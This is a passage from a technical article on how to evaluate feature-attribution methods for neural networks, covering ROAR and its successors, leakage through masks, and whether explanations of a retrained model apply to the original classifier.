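4. Train five new networks from random initial weights on the altered training pictures, and average their accuracy on the altered test pictures.
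5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
6. Compare the results with those for a random ranking.

A good ranking should lead to low accuracy, because the new networks are trained without the most useful pixels. As a second control, Hooker and colleagues used a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture without using the network.

They tested 18 estimators based on plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. The variants combine scores from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages these scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The experiments covered ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101 and required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. The table gives the accuracy after the top 90% of pixels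 were removed, where lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

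All three base methods did worse than random here. The gaps were smaller at lower removal rates, and guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad usually didn't help, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on every dataset.

Later tests only partly agree with these 2019 results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. When they ranked pixels by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods did identify important pixels. But when Brocki and Chung tested a ResNet-50 trained on random masks, signed integrated gradients performed far better than squared SmoothGrad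 on Food-101. ROAR ranks these two methods in the opposite order for the same dataset and architecture.

### A case with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the correct ranking. Each example has 16 features, and only the first four contain information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

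The random number $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by the features, and $\epsilon$ is a small separate error in each feature. The lists $a$ and $d$ contain fixed weights, and $a$ is zero for the 12 uninformative features.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and tested the correct ranking, a random one, and the correct one reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible because it puts all 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell fairly quickly as features were removed in this order, which made the ranking look reasonable. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear, which correctly showed that the ranking was a poor guide to the label.

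The original model reacted to the mask partly because it does rely on the uninformative features. These features contain the disturbance $\eta$, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract it from the informative ones. Take two features, $x_1 = 0.1z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The sign of $x_1 - x_2$ always gives the right label. If we replace $x_2$ with its mean of zero, the output becomes $0.1z + \eta$, which has the right sign only about 53% of the time. The model depends heavily on $x_2$, even though $x_2$ on its own contains no information about the label. The reversed ranking is therefore less wrong about which features the original model uses than about which features predict the label.

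### Redundant features and negative scores

ROAR can also give a good explanation a bad score when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose every picture of a fire engine shows a ladder and a red body, and either is enough to recognise it. The original network uses only the ladder, and an explanation correctly ranks the ladder first. New networks trained without the ladder learn to use the red body, so accuracy doesn't fall until both are gone.

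Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several removal rates, hoping that a sudden drop in accuracy will reveal a group of redundant features. They also warn that ROAR isn't suitable for models that ignore some features, such as decision stumps (trees with a single split), where a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks because all features can contribute to a prediction.

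Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, are less confident about deep networks, because a trained network is not guaranteed to use all the relevant features. They argue that ROAR implicitly tests whether an explanation finds everything relevant to the task, when an explanation should only have to find what the model uses.

They also identify a problem with negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the picture longest, even though they can be useful evidence. Suppose "beagle" and "basset" both have a logit of 0, and revealing a patch of fur raises them to 1 and 2. The fur supports "beagle", but the probability of "beagle" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the fur gets a negative score. Once the more specific evidence is gone, a new network can use the fur to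 recognise a dog of one of these two breeds.

The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In an example with integrated gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, this brought accuracy 6% below the level for random removal. Hooker and colleagues had similarly found that the base methods did slightly better than random when their scores were squared, which also removes the sign. Negative scores can therefore explain much of why the base methods did worse than a random ranking, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than squaring alone.

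### When the mask reveals the class

An explanation method computes its mask from the whole picture, so the mask can contain information about the pixels it hides. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a uniform patch. A network retrained on these pictures can then get every answer right by finding the patch. Because accuracy doesn't fall, a perfect explanation gets the worst possible score.

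They express the problem in terms of mutual information, $I$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the masked picture:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{test outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{visible pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

ROAR is supposed to measure the information in the visible pixels. The last term is the information the mask would add about the class if we already had the masked picture. It is zero when the picture itself shows where the mask is, as it does with a fixed fill colour, so nothing offsets the information in the mask. With two equally common classes, the left-or-right example gives 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 bits, so all the information comes from the mask.

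To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, small network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error, so the mitigating term must have been close to zero.

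The Birdsnap results of Hooker and colleagues fit this account. New networks reached 62.64% accuracy when trained on only the top tenth of the pixels as ranked by integrated gradients, and 60.30% when trained on only the bottom tenth. A random tenth gave about 38%, and the full pictures gave 66.65%. If only the pixel values mattered, it would be strange for both ends of the ranking to be nearly as informative as the whole picture. Negative scores probably explain part of this, since the bottom tenth contains the pixels with the most negative scores, but the positions of the visible pixels may also trace the outline of the bird.

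### ROAD: a fill that is harder to recognise

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), a test that fills the gaps so that the mask is harder to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network can't identify the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

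To test the new fill, they ranked eight explanation methods by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. A reliable test should give similar rankings both ways. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
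| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues found that retraining barely changed the rankings when they used noisy interpolation, so they left retraining out of ROAD. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

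SmoothGrad's ranking also depended on how the removed pixels were filled in. With a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but the best when the least important were removed first. With noisy interpolation, it was the best in both orders. Its masks also revealed the most about the class, so SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may come largely from this leak.

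Consistency doesn't prove that a test is right, however, because two removal orders can share the same bias. The new fill also removes less information, since neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89 and interpolation can restore much of an isolated pixel's value. A large hole becomes a smooth patch, which may still be unfamiliar to the original network. The method relies on properties of images, so it doesn't carry over to text or tables.

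The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that popular tests, including ROAD, give inconsistent results across models, datasets and even numbers of training epochs.

### Smooth masks get better scores

Blurring an importance map can improve its ROAR score, even though the blur uses no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a critique that first appeared in 2023, base their argument on the data processing inequality. This theorem states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If $Z$ stands for the model and the explanation method, $A$ for the original importance map and $\tilde{A}$ for the processed one, then for a given picture $X$

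$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

They prove with a two-pixel example that ROAR can still rate the processed map higher. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The original map gives the pixels scores of (2, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, depending on $Z$. Removing the higher-scoring pixel hides the label half the time, so the best retrained network is right 75% of the time. Processing replaces the two scores with their sum and a number slightly below it. The processed map is always the same, so it contains no information about $Z$. But it always ranks the first pixel higher, so removing the top pixel always hides the label. Accuracy falls to 50%, and ROAR therefore rates the processed map as the better explanation.

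To see whether this happens with real pictures, Song and colleagues smoothed importance maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (birds), using either a Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask doesn't remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues had also noticed that smoothing their own method's maps brought its ROAR result level with the best.

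The inequality alone doesn't show that these improvements are spurious. Correcting a clock that is always ten minutes fast adds no information about the time, but it makes the clock more useful. Similarly, blurring could remove noise from an importance map and bring its ranking closer to the truth.

A comparison of two random masks on CUB-200 provides stronger evidence. Accuracy was 70.99% when 50% of pixels were removed at scattered random positions, and 61.95% when 90% were removed. When one random rectangle of the same area was removed instead, accuracy was 28.15% and 5.33%. Neither mask uses any information about the model, but the rectangle would score as an excellent explanation against ROAR's usual random baseline.

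This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods remove whole objects, while the others spread their masks more widely. Song and colleagues found that a mask's total variation, which measures how much it changes from pixel to pixel, accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods. They recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. A stricter baseline would give each picture a mask computed for a different picture, which would be about equally smooth but unrelated to the content.

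### GOAR: changing pixels gradually

ROAR either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it alone, so it can miss differences between scores. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two inputs that differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. One explanation gives these pixels scores of (1, 2, 0), which match the differences, and another gives (2, 1, 0). ROAR gives both explanations the same result because either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the inputs apart, and accuracy falls only after both are removed.

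GOAR therefore subtracts a multiple of the importance scores from the picture, so that all pixels change at once and by different amounts. A new network could learn to recognise the subtracted pattern, which would be another leak. To prevent this, Park and colleagues add a little noise and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the result back into a realistic picture. They then retrain the network and count the examples it has misclassified at any subtraction strength tried so far. Without the diffusion model, every explanation method did worse than random, which suggests that the leak was severe.

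They also compared the tests on tabular data, using simple models whose important features are known. On an income dataset, GOAR's results correlated at 0.97 with the overlap between each explanation's top features and the correct ones. ROAR's results correlated at −0.75, so it tended to rank worse explanations higher.

GOAR's main drawback is that it needs a diffusion model suited to the data, and that model can fail to remove some patterns. GOAR also changes what the test measures by subtracting scores from pixel values. This makes sense for gradients, which are directions in the space of pictures, but less sense for Shapley values, which measure how much a pixel contributes to the output, not which way to change it. Park and colleagues accept that removing whole pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank individual pixels.

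### Fine-tuning once

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still describes ROAR as "one of the more defensible" tests because its retraining controls for the shift away from the training data. But retraining also lets the new networks learn from the shapes of the masks.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by keeping explanations out of the training. The original model is fine-tuned once on inputs with a random share of the parts removed, up to a limit $\beta$. As in counterfactual training, the masks can't reveal the label because they are random. The same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method.

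During the test, they remove a random selection of the parts that the explanation marks as important, and never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole input. If the explanation marks $s$ of $d$ parts and the test would normally remove a share $\alpha$ of them, it actually removes the share

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

For example, suppose an explanation marks 60 of 196 patches, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The test would normally remove 30 of the marked patches, but the limit reduces this to 19. The test then does the same with the unmarked patches. If the explanation is good, removing marked patches should reduce accuracy a lot, and removing unmarked patches should reduce it only a little.

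To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded explanations by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct order. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. This is good evidence, but random changes tend to make an importance map rougher, so a test that simply favours smooth maps might pass too. The limit on removal can also make important parts look unimportant, because if at most a tenth of the input is removed, redundant evidence is even more likely to survive than in ROAR.

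More recently, Cai and colleagues proposed keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, instead of removing them, and fine-tuning the original network on the resulting images. A good explanation should then preserve accuracy, and it no longer has to include every redundant copy of the evidence. The version that needs the least compute adjusts only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it is 100 times as fast as full retraining, and the resulting network stays closer to the original.

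This proposal loses the protection against leaks, because the network again trains on masks that come from the explanations. An explanation that kept a few pixels in the top left corner for every "cat" and in the bottom right for every "dog" could preserve accuracy without showing any evidence of either animal. Keeping pixels may also be a less demanding test than removing them. Hooker and colleagues tried keeping pixels with full retraining and found that the test distinguished poorly between explanation methods.

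All tests that rely on retraining or fine-tuning score an explanation method by accuracy over a whole dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such tests, points out that ROAR therefore does not directly assess the explanation of a specific input. A method with an excellent average score can still give a misleading explanation of one patient's scan.

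## Whether a retrained model is still the model being explained

Importance scores computed on a network retrained with masks describe the retrained network, and applying them to the original requires a further argument. The same problem arises when the scores come from the original network and the retrained network is used only to test them.

### Positions in the dispute

Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks they retrain for ROAR have the same architecture as the network that produced the importance scores but are not the same network. They argue that the test is still informative. If accuracy drops after the removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network did not use those pixels, or other pixels contain the same information.

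A drop in accuracy after retraining is better evidence about the original network than the absence of a drop. If the original network ignored the removed pixels, its output on the masked pictures would be the same as before, so a new network with the same weights would reach the original accuracy. If the new networks do clearly worse, the original probably used some of the removed pixels, as long as training finds a solution about as good as the original. But if accuracy doesn't drop, the original may still have depended on the removed pixels, as with the fire engine's ladder.

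For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining, so that the new model can't use them either. This is easy for a linear model, where an ignored input has a weight of zero. In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which pixels to mask, because the explanation is supposed to identify them.

Jain and colleagues consider it a drawback that retraining changes the model. The new network comes from a substantially different training procedure, so findings about its behaviour might not hold for the original. This is a large part of why they prefer to drop tokens from an unmodified vision transformer.

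Hase and colleagues agree that the mask-trained model is a different one, but they propose using it for the actual task, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. They see no ambiguity about why a fixed model's confidence fell, but they distrust explanations based on its response to masks if it wasn't trained on them.

Jain and colleagues and Hase and colleagues therefore both want the explanation and the predictions to come from one model. Jain and colleagues change how they remove inputs, while Hase and colleagues change the model. Hooker and colleagues accept a second model, but they use it to compare explanation methods over whole datasets, where a mismatch on individual pictures matters less.

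### Two identical features

A small example shows how much can change. Suppose every input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are either both 1 or both −1, equally often. The label is their shared value. The original model, $f(x) = x_1$, is always right and never uses $x_2$. Hiding a feature sets it to 0.

Now we train a second model on copies of the data with random features hidden. Its best prediction is the shared value when either feature is visible and 0 when both are hidden. One function that does this is $g(x) = \text{sign}(x_1 + x_2)$, which is 1, −1 or 0 when the sum is positive, negative or zero, respectively.

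The table gives the outputs for the input (1, 1). The last column is the benchmark for lost information.

| Visible features | Original model, zeros for hidden features | Mask-trained model | Original model, averaged over plausible completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

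With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of its contributions when it is revealed first and when it is revealed second. In the original model, revealing $x_1$ raises the output by 1 in both cases, so its score is 1. In the mask-trained model, $x_1$ adds 1 if it is revealed first and nothing if $x_2$ has already been revealed, so its score is 0.5.

Both answers are right, but they are about different functions. The two functions agree on every input that can occur and differ only on inputs that break the link between the features. For the input (1, −1), the original model outputs 1 and the mask-trained model outputs 0.

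Masked training favours using both features. If we hide each feature with probability one half, the original model fails whenever $x_1$ is hidden, so its average squared error is 0.5. The function $g$ fails only when both features are hidden, which gives an error of 0.25. Training that lowers this error will tend to move the model away from relying on a single feature.

The last column also shows a limit of the benchmark. When only $x_2$ is visible, every plausible completion has the same value for $x_1$, so the average output is 1, although the original model never uses $x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ with a zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. By the benchmark, this drop is entirely an effect of the zero rather than of lost information. But the drop also shows that the model depends on $x_1$ alone, so some of what the benchmark counts as missingness bias can be correct information about which inputs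 the model uses.

### What this means for an audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia classifier relies on a marker that one scanner prints in the corner of every image it takes. In the training data, that scanner was mostly used on patients with pneumonia. The lungs show the disease too, but the classifier has learned to use only the marker.

An auditor worried about how a classifier responds to black patches fine-tunes a copy of it on randomly masked images. The masks often hide the marker while the diagnosis stays the same, so the copy learns to use the lungs as well. If the marker and the lungs are each sufficient for the diagnosis, the marker's share of the credit falls from 1 to 0.5. With $k$ equally sufficient signs, each gets $1/k$, so with ten of them the marker's share is only 0.1. The auditor may then report that the marker is a minor factor, even though the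 classifier in use still relies on it alone and will fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

If the hospital replaces its classifier with the copy, the low score is good news, because the copy depends less on the marker. But the score gives no information about the diagnoses the old classifier has already made.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data.

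They calculated Shapley values for both networks in two ways. The first fills in hidden features with values from random other people, which can produce combinations that no real person has. This method gave sex a score of zero in the new network. The second fills in values that are plausible given the visible features, and it gave the two networks similar scores, including for sex. Other features in the data can reveal a person's sex, so a network can behave much as before without using that feature directly.

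Frye and colleagues conclude that the zero hides a bias, because two models that behave the same way on real people discriminate to the same degree. Their argument is persuasive if the concern is how the model treats women and men. But if a rule forbids using sex directly as an input, the zero is the relevant result, and it is correct.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who work on Shapley values disagree about which of these two ways of filling in features to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the main positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend filling in hidden features independently of the visible ones for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend the alternative for risk management, because filling in features independently means running the model on inputs that never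 occur.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor observational scores are right in general. Interventional scores are computed by drawing the hidden values without regard to the visible ones. They are "true to the model" in the sense that a feature that never affects the output gets zero. Observational scores, which are computed by drawing hidden values to match the visible ones, are "true to the data" in the sense that a feature gets credit if it is informative about the output, even when the model doesn't use it.

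In one example, a linear model predicts whether a person will die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not an input, so its interventional score is zero. Its observational score is not zero, because body mass index correlates with the features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues recommend interventional scores for a customer who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, on real loans and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking. This result nearly follows from the definition, because in a linear model the interventional score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much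 the output falls when we set the feature to its mean.

Their example for observational scores comes from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training penalises the absolute size of the weights and therefore tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The goal was to find the 40 genes, not to learn which of several correlated genes the Lasso had picked. Ranking the genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores.

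They then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so spreads the weight over correlated genes. Interventional scores recovered more of the true genes from this model than from the Lasso. Changing the model had much the same effect as changing how they filled in features. It was also far faster, since fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while one part of the observational calculation took six hours.

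Masked training resembles the Elastic Net in this respect. In the two-feature example, take a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and hide each feature with probability one half. Its average squared error is

$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\Bigr)^2 + \frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{4}$$

The second term penalizes squared weights. For a given total $w_1 + w_2$, it is smallest when the two weights are equal, so masked training spreads the model's reliance over redundant features. This helps when we want to learn about a disease but is a drawback when we want to learn about one particular classifier.

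The interventional choice is harder for deep networks than for linear models, though. A linear model responds predictably to any combination of values, but a deep network may respond erratically to an input unlike its training data. An explanation that is true to the model must then reflect that erratic response.

Unrealistic combinations of features can make an explanation misleading even when the model makes no mistakes on real data. Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features that were all noisy copies of one underlying value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, they reversed the first five features. A model called an isolation forest detected these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five reversed features the highest scores. When hidden features were replaced with values from random other points, the explanation failed to do this in a quarter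 of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Replacing them with values chosen to match the visible features led to far fewer errors. Mixing features from different points had itself created outliers, much as a black rectangle can create a new object in a photograph.

### Deploying the retrained model

If the mask-trained model also makes the predictions, there is no need to argue that its explanations apply to another model. In their work on vision transformers, Covert and colleagues call this the more direct option, but note that it can't explain a model trained without masks. The 2022 review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* similarly objects that training with missing inputs is not model-agnostic, because it works only if one can choose how to train the model.

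These objections are weak for a model still in development. Retraining usually lowers its accuracy slightly, and may even make it less dependent on a single clue. But if somebody else operates the model, or its past decisions are in dispute, deploying a retrained replacement doesn't explain the original.

### Retraining a copy to test explanations

ROAR tests explanations with networks that are never used to make real predictions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed EVAL-X, which does the same for a different kind of explanation, produced by methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input as the explanation, and a predictor guesses the label from those features alone.

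When the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to classify the input itself and encode the class in the position of the feature it picks. Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature per input is enough to encode the label if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. They demonstrate this on the MNIST handwritten digits with L2X, an existing method that trains the two together. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel.

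EVAL-X replaces the predictor with a network trained separately on random masks, where each feature has an even chance of being visible. As in counterfactual training, the masks can't reveal the label, and the ideal output is the probability of each label given the visible features. The table compares each method's own predictor with EVAL-X. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' selection method, also trains its predictor on random masks.

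| Selection method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The figure for L2X is about what always guessing the same digit would give. EVAL-X's results call for some caution, because it had practically no training on single pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random mask almost always leaves between 350 and 434 of them visible. The low figure for L2X is surely right, since one pixel can't identify a digit, but EVAL-X could underrate 30 well-chosen pixels. Jethani and colleagues address this by comparing EVAL-X with separate models trained for each set of features, and report similar results.

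They also asked two radiologists to rank four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This supports the claim that EVAL-X favours selections with real evidence for the label, but it doesn't show that any classifier used that evidence.

Hase and colleagues object mainly that EVAL-X is a different network from the one that performs the task, so an explanation can score well with EVAL-X without being faithful to the task model. In the two-feature example, EVAL-X would give $x_2$ the same score as $x_1$ because both predict the label perfectly, but only $x_1$ explains the original model.

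Frye and colleagues used a small dataset to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of other drugs. They trained a separate random forest for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of features, then used the forests' accuracy to calculate each feature's average contribution. These contributions agreed with the Shapley values they got from a single fixed forest by filling in hidden features with plausible values.

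This agreement is expected if the fixed forest is near-optimal, because its average over plausible completions and the retrained forests then estimate the same probabilities. But the agreement doesn't show that the fixed forest uses the features in those proportions. In the two-feature example, $f$ is also optimal, and retraining would give the features equal credit even though $f$ uses only one of them. The safest conclusion to draw from a retrained copy is which features are useful for the task.

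### Training a surrogate

A surrogate learns from the original model's outputs instead of the labels, as did the copies that Covert and colleagues fine-tuned to handle missing patches. Ideally, it outputs the original's average prediction given the visible parts. *Explaining by Removing* shows that this is the optimal output under both squared error and cross-entropy with the original's probabilities as the target. So that the surrogate can tell a missing value from an ordinary one, we can give it the mask as an extra input or use a fill value that never occurs in the data.

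*FastSHAP* (2021), a method that trains a network to output Shapley values directly, uses such a surrogate by default. The original model still makes the predictions.

The difference between a surrogate and EVAL-X appears when the original model is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels every husky in the snow a wolf. A network trained on the true labels learns to label these pictures as huskies, so its explanations won't reveal the error. A surrogate learns to output "wolf", like the original, so its explanations can help show whether the snow causes the error. Jethani and colleagues allow for this use, since their definition of a good selection can refer to a trained model instead of the true labels.

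A surrogate still can't show which of several redundant inputs the original uses. It learns only from the original's outputs on real inputs, so two models that agree on every real input have the same ideal surrogate. In the two-feature example, $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ have the same ideal surrogate, which gives both features a score of 0.5.

Explanations from a surrogate therefore describe what we should expect from the original model given only the visible parts of the input. This is useful for finding hidden proxies, such as features that reveal a person's sex. The explanations don't describe what the original would do if the marker were removed from a scan and everything else stayed the same. Real surrogates are also imperfect, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* identifies the effect of this on the scores as a subject for future research.

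### How far retraining changes a model

Agreement on ordinary inputs is the easiest thing to measure, but it is weak evidence that an explanation of the retrained model also applies to the original. In the two-feature example, the original and mask-trained models both classify every real input correctly, yet half of the credit moves from one feature to the other.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, measured agreement for a retraining method designed to stay close to the original. They start with an exact copy $g$ of the original classifier $f$. For each training picture, they look for a small set of pixels that preserves the copy's output when a uniform colour covers the rest. They then adjust the copy to reduce

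$$\lVert g(x) - g(x_m) \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert_1$$

where $x_m$ is the masked picture. The first term makes the copy insensitive to the covered pixels, and the second keeps its outputs on complete pictures close to the original's. They repeat the two steps while shrinking the set of visible pixels.

The copy matched the original's prediction for 99.6% of complete pictures in a harder version of MNIST, all of the chest X-rays, and 99.5% of portraits labelled by hair colour.

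The X-rays also provide evidence about whether the retrained model has the same reasons for its predictions as the original. Bhalla and colleagues had added a barely visible patch of noise to every "normal" scan before training the original classifier. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia scans instead, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch and not on the lungs. After retraining, the explanations still highlighted the patch. Their average intersection over union with the true patch (the overlap divided by the combined area) was 0.821, which corresponds to about 90% of the highlighted pixels being correct. Four gradient-based methods scored between 0.000 and 0.528.

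Retraining seems to have preserved the known reliance on the patch here, probably partly because of the choice of masks. The method searches for the pixels that the copy relies on and leaves them visible, so training doesn't push the copy to use evidence in the lungs. Random masks would often hide the patch and reward the copy for using the lungs instead.

Nobody knows the original network's reasons for classifying the portraits as it did. For grey hair, the explanations highlighted wrinkles and bow ties as well as the hair itself. The original may have used these clues, or only the copy may have picked them up during retraining, and 99.5% agreement between the two networks is consistent with either possibility.

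Bhalla and colleagues prove that their method's explanations recover all the pixels that predict the label, but only if the classifier is optimal and the data contain no redundant evidence. The two-feature example violates the second condition because both features predict the label, but one is enough to preserve the output.

In the census experiment by Frye and colleagues, the two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data, only about a percentage point less than the portrait classifiers, yet the interventional score for sex fell to zero in the second network. They had trained that network to produce this change, so the result isn't typical of masked training, but it shows that scores can change a lot even when predictions stay nearly identical.

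For text classifiers, the scores of Hase and colleagues allow a rough comparison with ordinary variation between training runs. Their 95% confidence intervals take the choice of seed into account. With LIME explanations, comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets for which they report it in their main results:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 ± 2.8 | 75.3 ± 1.9 |
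| BoolQ | 52.0 ± 3.7 | 36.3 ± 3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 ± 5.7 | 34.0 ± 4.2 |
| FEVER | 33.9 ± 3.4 | 22.1 ± 2.4 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 ± 4.8 | 28.6 ± 2.2 |

The intervals don't overlap on any dataset, so masked training changed the classifiers' behaviour more than a new seed would. But the scores measure how far confidence falls, which can differ even if both classifiers rely on the same words.

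For images, Jain and colleagues don't report how often an original network and its retrained version agree when nothing is masked. Their two vision transformers behaved similarly on masked images, but they may still rely on different patches.

A direct comparison would use an explanation method that needs no masks to measure the overlap between the original model's most important features and the retrained copy's. The baseline should be the overlap between two ordinary models trained with different seeds, which was 68% for plain gradients on the text classifiers of Zafar and colleagues. If the original and its mask-trained copy also overlapped by 68%, that would be no worse than ordinary retraining, but an overlap of 40% would suggest that masked training had changed what the model relies on.

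When researchers suspect a model relies on a particular clue, a more decisive test is to create complete inputs on which the clues disagree, as Bhalla and colleagues did when they moved the noise patches to the pneumonia scans. Running the same test on the retrained copy would show whether it still relies on the patch. In the two-feature example, the input (1, −1) is enough to tell the two models apart. But someone has to think of the right clue first, and people often compute importance scores to find such clues.
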